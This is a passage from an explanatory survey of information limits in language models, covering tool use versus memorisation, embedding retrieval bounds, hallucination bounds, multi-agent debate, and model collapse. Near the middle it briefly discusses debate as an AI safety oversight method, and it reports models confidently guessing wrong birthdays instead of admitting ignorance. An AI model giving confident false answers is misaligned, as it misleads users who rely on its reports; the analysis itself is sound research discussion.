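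parameters = 8.14 × facts + 5,171

which gives about 412,000 parameters for 50,000 facts. An average fact in these biographies contains 7.8 bits, so each additional parameter stored about 1 bit, near the bottom of the range in the table.

For models with a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Below that point, they mostly memorised the answers anyway, and when given a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Above it, they learned to write queries that also worked for people they had never seen. Giving a model a tool therefore doesn't ensure that it learns to use it, and these models learned to do so only when the training data contained enough different facts.

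The researchers then taught between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts to six existing models, ranging from SmolLM 2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They measured each model's general ability with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a text. Models that memorised the facts got worse at this test, especially the small ones, and even the larger models declined beyond 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query the database kept nearly all of their ability. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make them use the tool, while memorising took far longer.

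Houliston and colleagues give two explanations for the decline. The more plausible one is that training on new facts disturbs weights the model also uses for other things. If so, a gentler method of adding facts might avoid much of the damage without a database. Their other explanation, limited capacity, is poorly supported. The 50,000 facts contain about 390,000 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter even the smallest model can store 270 million, so the new facts would take up about 0.14% of its capacity.

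Using the database also makes each answer slower, because the model has to write a query and wait for the result. Training on tool use was sometimes unstable unless the researchers stopped it early. *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, the version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, makes the same main claims.

### Checking sums with a tool

Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, make a similar argument about verifiers, which are models that check their own or other models' answers. Their simplified verifier decides whether an equation a + b = c is correct, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such equations. According to their lemma, any training method that comes close to the lowest possible error must leave on the order of M³ bits of information about its training examples in the weights, which is on the order of a billion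 bits for numbers up to 999. If the verifier has a tool that checks the sum, the requirement falls to zero.

The second result follows almost directly from its assumption that the tool-based check is always right. The first is doubtful for addition, because a method that ignored its examples and always produced weights that add digit by digit would make no mistakes, yet its weights would contain no information about the examples. The lemma would make more sense for a table that follows no rule, such as people's birthplaces.

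Even so, Kang and colleagues found a practical benefit. They asked Llama models to verify calculations with several three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model remained stable without any tool. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference. In the full method, the small model generates several solutions to a problem, uses code to discard those with wrong calculations, and scores the rest. With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH, a set of competition problems.

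### Which documents a search can return

A database query with an exact name finds the right record. For questions in ordinary language, many systems instead use an embedding model, which turns each document and the question into a vector of d numbers. The system then returns the k documents whose vectors best match the question's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that d limits which sets of documents such a search can return.

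Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some question should return exactly that set. Suppose also that each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two questions return different sets, the first must favour some document over another by 2γ, and the second must favour them in the opposite order. This forces the two question vectors at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector without any overlap, and all the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

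number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

As with the weights, there are only so many distinguishable settings, and here each one can serve only one set of documents. With a required gap of 0.2, the least number of dimensions is:

| Documents in the store | Any 2 documents | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
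| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

According to Weller and colleagues, most systems for web-scale search use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

The bound depends on the required gap between scores. If scores could differ by arbitrarily small amounts, 2k dimensions would be enough to return any set of k documents from a store of any size, by a classical result about points on a curve. For example, four dimensions would be enough to return any pair from a billion documents. Real systems round their numbers and must handle imprecise wording, so they need some gap, but its size is a matter of judgement.

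Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. They fitted the vectors directly to the right answers, without a language model, and added documents until some pair could no longer be retrieved. Retrieving every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4. Extrapolating far beyond the small vectors they tested, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can handle all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million.

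LIMIT, a test for real retrieval systems, is simple for a person. It has 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each question has two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every pair in that group. The leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the correct documents even when they could return 100 per question. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, scored nearly perfectly.

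The theorem does not explain these failures. With only the 46 relevant documents in the store, vectors fitted directly to the answers needed only 12 dimensions, yet embedding models with thousands of dimensions still failed. Weller and colleagues conclude that the models have other weaknesses. Training one of them on similar questions barely helped. Keyword search also did worse when the researchers replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, and its score fell by more than 89%.

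When Gemini 2.5 Pro had all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in its context, it answered every question correctly. It could compare each question with the full text, so it didn't depend on a single vector per document. But this only works if the documents fit into the context, and a store of 50 million documents needs a method that takes less compute to choose which ones the model reads.

### What reaches the answer

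The amount a model can read limits each answer, however large the store is. A 256,000-token window holds at most 544 kilobytes, much less than the 450 megabytes that a billion parameters can store. A search that returns 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each nearly fills the window. To find the average age of a million people in a database, a model might need to read 20 million tokens of records, unless the database calculates the average itself.

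The store's accuracy matters as much as its size. If the database lists the wrong birthplace for Thierry de Sienne, the lookup circuit copies the mistake into the answer. The weights may hold enough information to reveal an error about a famous person, but they probably don't for an obscure one, and a model needs the store most for obscure facts.

### A bound on hallucination

Training data also limits what a model knows, whatever the model's size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a lower bound on how often a model produces false statements and claims that the analysis also covers models with search.

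The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Consider all plausible statements of some kind, of which V are valid and E are errors. A test shows the model a mixture, half valid statements drawn from the distribution behind the training data and half errors chosen at random. It counts a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − V/E − δ

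where the error rate is how often the model's own output is false. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual probability in that distribution.

For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, nothing there distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a bound for this case. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after its main training. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a standard statistical estimate of how much the data leaves out.

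The bound assumes that the training data contains no errors, which makes the result stronger, since false data would tend to add mistakes. The assumption that δ is small matters more. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and it doesn't violate the bound because its δ is large. The model rejects nearly every true birthday in the test, so about half its verdicts are wrong and the first term is close to 1. But it also puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training data, so δ is close to 1 as well. The two cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

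The main phase of training teaches models to imitate text, which tends to keep δ small. Developers then train the model further to be a useful assistant, and it could learn to admit ignorance at that stage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that it often doesn't because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, describes three attempts to get his birthday from the model DeepSeek-V3, which was told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

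The proof makes no assumption about how a model arrives at its probabilities, so the inequality also holds for a model with a search tool. However, it gives a high minimum error rate only when the model can't tell true statements from false ones, and search can help with that. If the search finds a reliable page with the right date, the system can separate that date from the 364 wrong ones, and the minimum falls to about zero. If the search succeeded for 19 out of 20 of the birthdays that the model would otherwise get wrong, the 20% would fall to about 1%. A system that relies on search results also needn't match the distribution of its training text, so δ may no longer be small. The claim that the analysis covers search is therefore correct for the inequality, but the 20% doesn't carry over to a model that can look up birthdays.

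Search does little to fix errors that don't come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and a one-line program could find it from the word in the question.

When a search finds nothing, the system must guess or abstain, as the model would without search. Under the usual scoring, guessing still gets more points on average than abstaining. If a test deducted one point for each wrong answer, a random guess at a birthday would lose 0.99 points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

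## Copies of a model that debate each other

When a search finds nothing about an obscure person's birthday, asking a second copy of the same model won't help, because both copies have the same weights. The copies can still give different answers by chance. In a multi-agent debate, several copies answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reports that debate did better than a single copy on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge.

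Shin (2026) argues in *The Reasoning Trap*, a single-author preprint, that copies of a model that debate each other tend to keep the right answer but lose track of the evidence for it, a problem that accuracy tests don't detect. Shin explains this with a conservation bound, a theorem that applies to closed debates, in which no information arrives after the start.

### Information about the evidence

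Suppose the copies receive a medical claim together with evidence E, such as the abstract of a paper. Call everything they write in the first round O⁰, everything in the next round O¹, and so on. The theorem is

I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ)

and it has four conditions:

- All steps use the same weights.
- The copies receive the evidence once, at the start.
- Each round depends only on the previous round's output and the weights.
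- The protocol treats the agents symmetrically when it combines their outputs.

This is the data processing inequality applied to rounds of debate instead of people in a relay. If the abstract reports a trial of 40 patients and none of the copies' first answers include that number, later rounds cannot recover it.

The proof assumes only that each round works from the previous one and that no model goes back to the evidence. Shin accepts that the limit also applies when different models debate each other, and it holds however a protocol combines outputs.

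Information about the evidence does not always fall when different discussions could lead to the same next output, as with a vote or a summary, although Shin also claims that it must. A summary that leaves out only repetition loses none of this information, even though nobody could reconstruct the discussion from it. Debaters can also avoid the loss by keeping a full transcript and adding to it each round. The transcript then holds exactly as much information about the evidence as it did after the first round.

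### Rereading and voting

A companion theorem covers protocols that keep all earlier output and add text written with access to the evidence. Under these protocols, information cannot fall, and it rises if the new text contains something about the evidence that the old text didn't. Keeping the old text prevents a fall, even if the added text is gibberish. Rereading the evidence makes a rise possible but doesn't guarantee one. A protocol that rereads the evidence but discards its earlier output can lose or gain information.

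Another result concerns votes. If a debate ends in a choice among K options, the result v satisfies

I(E;v) ≤ log₂ K

so a choice between two verdicts carries at most one bit about the evidence, and a choice among four carries at most two. The full count of votes can carry slightly more. Three agents choosing among three options can produce ten different counts, or up to 3.3 bits.

The correct answer to a yes-or-no question takes at most one bit, so we can infer little from this limit about whether the vote is right. But because of the limit, someone who sees only the result cannot learn why the evidence supports it.

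### Scoring the support for an argument

Nobody has a good way to measure the mutual information between an abstract and a debate about it. Shin therefore uses a substitute, the Supported Faithfulness Score, which software computes in three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the text into separate claims.
2. One program measures how similar each claim is in meaning to each passage of the evidence, on a scale up to 1, and another decides whether the passage implies the claim. The claim receives the similarity to the best-matching passage that implies it, or zero if none does.
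3. The score is the average over all the claims.

If a text makes four claims, two with support at similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and two without any, it scores 1.4/4 = 0.35.

Shin acknowledges that this score is not mutual information, and the two can move in opposite directions. A text that copies out the evidence and adds an equal number of unsupported claims carries all the information but scores about 0.5. One short, well-supported sentence can score nearly 1 while carrying few bits. The score can also rise in a closed debate, even though the information cannot, because a debater may drop an unsupported claim or recall from training a true statement that the evidence supports. In one of Shin's debates, the average score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth.

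Human judgement did not provide a check on the score. Raters judged how faithful texts were to the evidence, but they agreed barely more often than chance, so Shin dropped a planned comparison. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the program that splits the text did not change the ranking of methods. But that test covered only three methods, and two random rankings of three things agree one time in six.

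### Sixteen ways to check a claim

Shin had GPT-4o check 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with matching abstracts, using 16 methods. The most relevant results are:

| Method | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no debate | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| SocraSynth, a debate in turns | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| DebateCV, a debate | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
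| Self-questioning without rereading | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning with rereading | 48.2% | 0.343 |

DebateCV kept 88% of the accuracy of a single answer, but its support score fell by 43%. Majority voting cut the score to 1.7% of the baseline. Shin proposes a remedy in which one role asks questions about weak points in the argument and another answers them from the evidence. This restored 98% of the score. But a single answer without any debate still did better than the remedy on both measures, with accuracy 10.6 percentage points higher.

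Scores collapsed under voting because the output was a verdict of about 30 characters, with no argument to score. A single model told to reply with one word would presumably score about the same.

The two questioning methods test the theorem most directly, because Shin predicted before the experiment that rereading would make the difference. Rereading added 0.035 to the score, but SocraSynth scored 0.136 below a single answer, a difference nearly four times as large. Self-questioning without rereading was also closed, yet it scored far higher than the debates, so most of the loss in debate must come from something other than being closed. One possible cause is the prompts, which Shin says push debaters to win and questioners to verify. Adding document retrieval to a debate did not help (0.204).

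The paper is inconsistent about UDPO, another debate method. The text says UDPO's score collapsed to about zero, like majority voting's, but the results table gives 0.207.

Shin repeated the experiment on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia. Voting again reduced the score almost to zero. SocraSynth again scored lower than a single answer, but by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. On FEVER, the remedy used evidence the model had written itself, so this experiment didn't retest rereading.

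### Debates and long reasoning that can reread

Many debates are not closed, because chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation, including the first message, for each reply. Evidence in that message remains available in every round unless someone removes it.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, describe such a debate for checking claims. One debater supports the claim, the other attacks it, both have the same evidence, and a moderator decides when to stop and gives the verdict. Accuracy was 3.0% higher than with earlier methods when human fact-checkers selected the evidence, and 1.8% higher when it was retrieved automatically. Some of this gain may come from extra training they gave the moderator. Like Shin, they call their method DebateCV, but Shin describes a "conformity-vote variant" and does not cite them, so the two protocols may differ.

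Shin extends the theorem to single models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, arguing that each reasoning step processes the evidence again, so longer chains "sharpen rather than escape the bound". The argument fails if the evidence is still in the context, because a transformer can attend to all of it on every pass. A long chain of thought may drift from the evidence, but the data processing inequality doesn't force it to.

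The bound does apply to a recurrent model that has read a document once and has only its fixed state to work from. It also applies to an agent whose harness has replaced a long document with a summary, until the agent reopens the document.

### Hard questions that need no new information

An information bound doesn't limit what debaters can compute. For example, copies in a closed debate about how to factor a large number already have all the information they need, and one can propose factors for another to check.

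Complexity theorists have studied how much a weak judge can learn to trust from a stronger party, called a prover, in what they call an interactive proof. Suppose the judge has two networks of 1,000 points and wants to know whether they really differ or are the same network with the points renumbered. No fast method is known that is guaranteed to work on every pair. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described how the judge can use a prover without trusting it:

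1. The judge secretly picks one of the two networks at random and renumbers its points at random.
2. The judge shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times.

If the networks differ, a strong enough prover is always right. If they are the same, the prover can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The two networks already determined the answer, so the judge has gained the result of a computation but no new information. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such exchanges can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

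Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018 on similar grounds. In their version, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose the question is who wins from a given position in a board game with 10 possible moves each turn and 40 turns left. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to continue, far too many to check. But if each debater plays one side, the judge only has to see how one 40-move game ends. With perfect play, the debater who is right wins. In theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the correct verdict on any problem in PSPACE this way. If only one system offers a proof, the same judge can only handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

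According to Shin, safety proposals based on debate fail without outside evidence. The theorem doesn't support this for questions that are hard because they take a lot of computation, but it does matter when the verdict depends on a document that neither the debaters nor the judge can reopen. The 2018 result's assumption of perfect play is a more serious worry, since two copies of a model may both miss the winning move.

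*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a different limit. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the right answer after the first round. Those conditions cannot hold for debaters who can recognise a correct solution when they see it, because they would shift towards it on average.

There is some evidence that discussion helps even without new information. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) studies agents that each see part of a situation and must decide together. In one test, every agent received all the observations. With GLM-4.7 or GPT-4.1-mini, agents that discussed the decision still did significantly better than a single agent with the same observations. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Agents also write more text when they discuss, so part of the gain may come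 from extra computation that a single agent could have done too.

### Agents that know different things

Agents with private evidence or tools do bring each other new information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents judge whether a machine is faulty, each with its own sensor reading that is right 70% of the time. One reading carries 0.12 bits about the machine's state, and three independent readings together carry 0.31 bits. A majority vote of the three readings is right 78% of the time.

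All three agents also see the result of the same inspection, which makes pooling their forecasts harder. Suppose a fault and no fault were equally likely at first, and the inspection makes the odds of a fault 4 to 1. A reading of "fault" multiplies the odds by 7/3, so an agent with such a reading reports odds of 9.3 to 1. If all three readings say "fault", the correct odds are

4 × (7/3)³ = 51 to 1

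but multiplying the three reports together gives 813 to 1, because this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by the inspection's odds twice gives the right answer. One of the pooling methods in the experiment makes this kind of correction, using a separate forecast based only on what everyone can see.

Sharing forecasts does not help in another task from the same experiment, in which one agent knows an error code and the other has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of 64 codes. Neither agent can do better than 50% alone, and pooling two forecasts of 50% gives 50%. If the agent with the code speaks first, it needs 6 bits to identify the code, and the other can reply with the decision in 1 bit. If the agent with the manual has to send a single message without knowing the code, it must send nearly the whole table. So the same two agents with the same evidence may succeed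 or fail depending on who speaks first and what form their messages take.

The data processing inequality still applies to a group of debating copies if the boundary is drawn around everything that any of them has seen. No discussion can produce more information about the answer than their combined evidence contains, and most produce less. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) shows how voting and debate can both lose information that the agents hold jointly. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that current models do not reliably combine what they separately know. It also points out that an agent announcing only its chosen action does not reveal how sure it was.

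*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a message can contain everything the receiver needs and still be hard to use. Two replies may both determine the right action, yet the receiver may be able to act on only one.

Different models differ in their weights as well as their evidence. If one model's training data runs a year later than the other's, it can tell the other who won an election in that year, even if neither has any documents. This doesn't contradict Shin's theorem, which limits information about the evidence supplied at the start and doesn't cover information about the answer from other sources.

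### One agent or several on the same budget

Several agents usually write more text than one, so a fair comparison has to control for the amount of computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the data processing inequality to argue that a single agent should win on equal terms. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

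I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

and the best possible guess from C is wrong no more often than the best possible guess from M. The reason is that someone who has C could write the messages, then do whatever the last agent in the group would have done. But this person would have to do all the group's work. The proof therefore compares ideal readers with unlimited computation, and it cannot tell which arrangement of a real model uses a fixed number of tokens better.

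Tran and Kiela tested that directly with four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as where the founder of some company was born. They capped the tokens that each system could use for thinking. In the sequential design, agents solve one part of the question each and pass their results on. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge chooses. Average accuracy was:

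| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens no system produced useful reasoning. The single agent had the highest average at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but its lead over debate and the ensemble had nearly disappeared by 10,000. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the standard single agent on the harder questions at every budget. The systems had equal token caps, but the single agent used fewer tokens than its cap allowed, often about half as many as the sequential system on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

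On 1,175 of these questions, the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash got 389 right and the sequential system got 337 right. At least one of them was right on 461, or 39%. Combining the two could therefore raise accuracy by up to six percentage points over the single agent, given a reliable way to choose between their answers.

When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced the sequential system was clearly better. They suggest that the messages may preserve more than a single agent extracts from a damaged context. If both systems read the same damaged text, though, the inequality still implies that an ideal single reader would do at least as well as the sequential system. The reversal then shows that the actual model is far from ideal, and that splitting the work helps it process the text.

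Anchan and Sen estimate when splitting pays off. A single agent's context grows with each step, which raises its error rate. A fresh agent for each step avoids this, but each handover loses something, because the next agent sees only a summary. They illustrate this with a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens and each summary takes 300. The single agent's error rate starts at about 1% per transaction and reaches 19% by the hundredth, while a handover causes an error about 2% of the time. These assumptions give the following chances of finishing without a mistake:

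| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% |

The ledger figures are invented, but Anchan and Sen then measured the real rates for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with agents that each handled five transactions. From these rates they predicted that splitting would do better beyond about 10 transactions. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100, and the success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they did not confirm where the crossover falls.

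A separate test suggests one reason long contexts cause errors. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers barely changed and was about 6% with the longest text. But as the text grew longer, the model more often left out the final line where it was instructed to put its answer, and with the longest text it did so in about a quarter of its replies.

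The results Anchan and Sen report from other researchers also depend on the task and the design. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that taking the most common of several independent answers beat six automated multi-agent systems in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. However, on a task with investors' transactions buried in long price tables, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6.

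Whether voting beats longer thinking depends on how many of their mistakes the copies share. In an example by Anchan and Sen, a short answer is wrong 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking by one agent reduces this to 8%. If all copies share a fifth of the errors, a large enough vote reduces the error to about 3%. If they share half, even an unlimited number of votes leaves it at about 8%, no better than the single agent.

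## Learning in a closed system from one's own output

Debate leaves a model's weights unchanged, but developers can also train a model on text that it or its predecessors wrote. The two best-known accounts of such training seem to contradict each other. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) argues that a closed system could keep improving far beyond its starting point. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on their own output got worse with each generation.

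### An observer outside the system

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a closed system as one with no inputs and no outputs that changes over time. "Closed" has its informational sense here. Within the system is an agent, such as a language model, which does have inputs and outputs. Outside is an observer who measures how well the agent performs but cannot send the result back in. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a program that marks its work. Schaul calls the process self-improvement if the agent's output affects what it later learns from and its performance rises. He gives three conditions:

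- **Feedback.** The internal score must agree with the observer's judgement, and keep agreeing as the agent changes. An agent can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but not to correct the feedback.
- **Coverage.** The agent must keep generating experience across everything the observer cares about. A score that ranks the best behaviour highest is no help if the agent never tries that behaviour.
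- **Scale.** The system needs enough computing power and memory, which Schaul regards as a practical problem that may be temporary.

His example is a system for proving theorems. The observer wants to know only whether it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. The system contains an agent that writes proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection that Lean accepts. It can also invent lemmas, smaller results that help with later proofs. As the agent accumulates lemmas, it proves more of the collection, and it might eventually prove the hypothesis.

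Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, but he thinks no current training method has good enough feedback for language in general. Human ratings come from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate them can be exploited. He proposes having the agent play many "language games", each with rules for an exchange between players and a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for good use of language in general.

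Something still has to choose which games are worth playing. Schaul expects this to be easier than judging every answer, because the system can play a game for a while and then see whether that helped. But in a closed system, this judgement must also come from inside the system, so the feedback condition applies to it. Schaul argues for a research programme and reports no experiments.

### Model collapse

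Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, from 115 to 34. The model then generated a new dataset of the same size by continuing passages from the original. The researchers trained the next generation on that dataset, had it generate another, and so on.

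Perplexity on real articles rose over the generations, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, though not very accurately, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made matters worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

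Part of the cause is that each generation learns from a limited sample. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study simple cases where this is the only source of error. In one, a computer draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeats. The standard fit measures the spread around the sample's own average, which always lies at least as close to the numbers as the true centre does. On average, this makes the fitted variance 99% of the previous one. After 100 generations, the expected variance as a fraction of the original is

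0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still goes to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average at its starting value, while the typical run has about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues against judging collapse by averages over many runs, since a developer of large models can afford only one.

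Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues derive a formula for word frequencies that gives a word that appeared once in the original data about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that appeared ten times about an 82% chance. As in the relay of copied bits, information about the original cannot increase from one generation to the next.

Sampling alone destroys a large dataset very slowly, because the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) concludes from a similar simple model that total collapse poses virtually no threat at present. Real models can degrade sooner, because they also make errors that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Shumailov and colleagues note that a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and that training may not find the best weights.

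### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such experiments discard the old data in each round, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that served as real data, so in this experiment the original data only had to come from outside the loop.

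The difference can be calculated exactly for linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum to noisy data. Let c be the squared error of the first model. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n × c. If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65c. The data from generation i make up 1/i of the total, so their noise shifts the fit by only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. For comparison, the last row below assumes 100 batches of real data, each much larger than the number of weights to fit:

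| Training data for the 100th model | Squared error compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| Only the 99th model's output | 100 times |
| Original data and all later output | 1.63 times |
| 100 batches of real data | About 0.01 times |

Accumulation prevents the error from growing without limit, but every later model in this calculation is worse than the first, because the synthetic data contain nothing new about the source. The language models that improved slightly also trained for more steps as their datasets grew, which may explain the gain. In a test on face images, error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

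Whether the second row counts as collapse depends on the definition. It doesn't count for Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use the term for error that grows without bound. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) would count it, because it defines collapse as significantly more error than the same amount of natural data would give. This difference may partly explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

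In practice new real data also keep arriving, mixed with synthetic data that developers cannot reliably filter out. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this for a bell curve refitted to all the data so far. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the following product, added up over all batches t, grows without limit:

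(real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far)

This product is the exchange term, the outside information that enters with each batch. Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough for the error of the estimated centre to go to zero. With batches of equal size, a share that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t is also enough, but one that shrinks as t^−0.1 is not. If no real data arrive after the start, the squared error stays below twice its initial value but does not go to zero.

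Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When most of each batch is synthetic, the update rule implies that the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2s), where n is the amount of data and s is the share of each batch that is real. Halving the squared error then requires about 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 1% is real. If most of each batch were real, it would require about twice as much.

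Short loops with little synthetic data appear safe. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models kept their performance over one to three rounds with 10% to 20% synthetic data.

### What the rules already determine

Collapse is a loss of information about a source outside the loop. Schaul's theorem prover isn't trying to match such a source, because the rules of logic already determine which proofs are valid. A limit on description length makes this precise. The description length K of a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. For any program and input,

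K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + a small constant

This is because one way to print the output is to store the program and the input, then run the program on the input. Any random numbers the program uses count as part of the input.

A program could go through all possible texts in order of length, have Lean check each one, and stop at the first valid proof of a given statement. It needs only Lean, the statement and a few lines of code. If the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean's logic, the shortest one therefore has a short description, even if it runs to a million pages. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are already 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 symbols, so the program would never reach that proof in practice. An agent that has learned which lemmas are useful can find proofs with far less searching. That knowledge is the result of computation, as the factors of a large number are.

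Checking proofs with Lean is also why this loop need not degrade like the one in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Lean keeps false proofs out of the training data, while their loop had no check that would have rejected the jackrabbits as a mistake. A sound checker doesn't guarantee variety, since an agent could keep proving easy variants of one theorem, so Schaul also needs the coverage condition.

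A closed system cannot learn facts that nothing inside it determines. Schaul imagines a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for millennia. They might work out a great deal of mathematics, but if none of them had ever looked through a telescope, they could not work out how many moons Jupiter has. Many answers would fit everything they knew, and no score they could invent would identify the right one. If they flipped coins to choose a number, the description length of what they wrote would increase, but they would learn nothing about Jupiter. Schaul's claim that Socratic learning is limited only by time and gradual misalignment can therefore be true only for questions whose answers are already determined by the system's initial rules and data.

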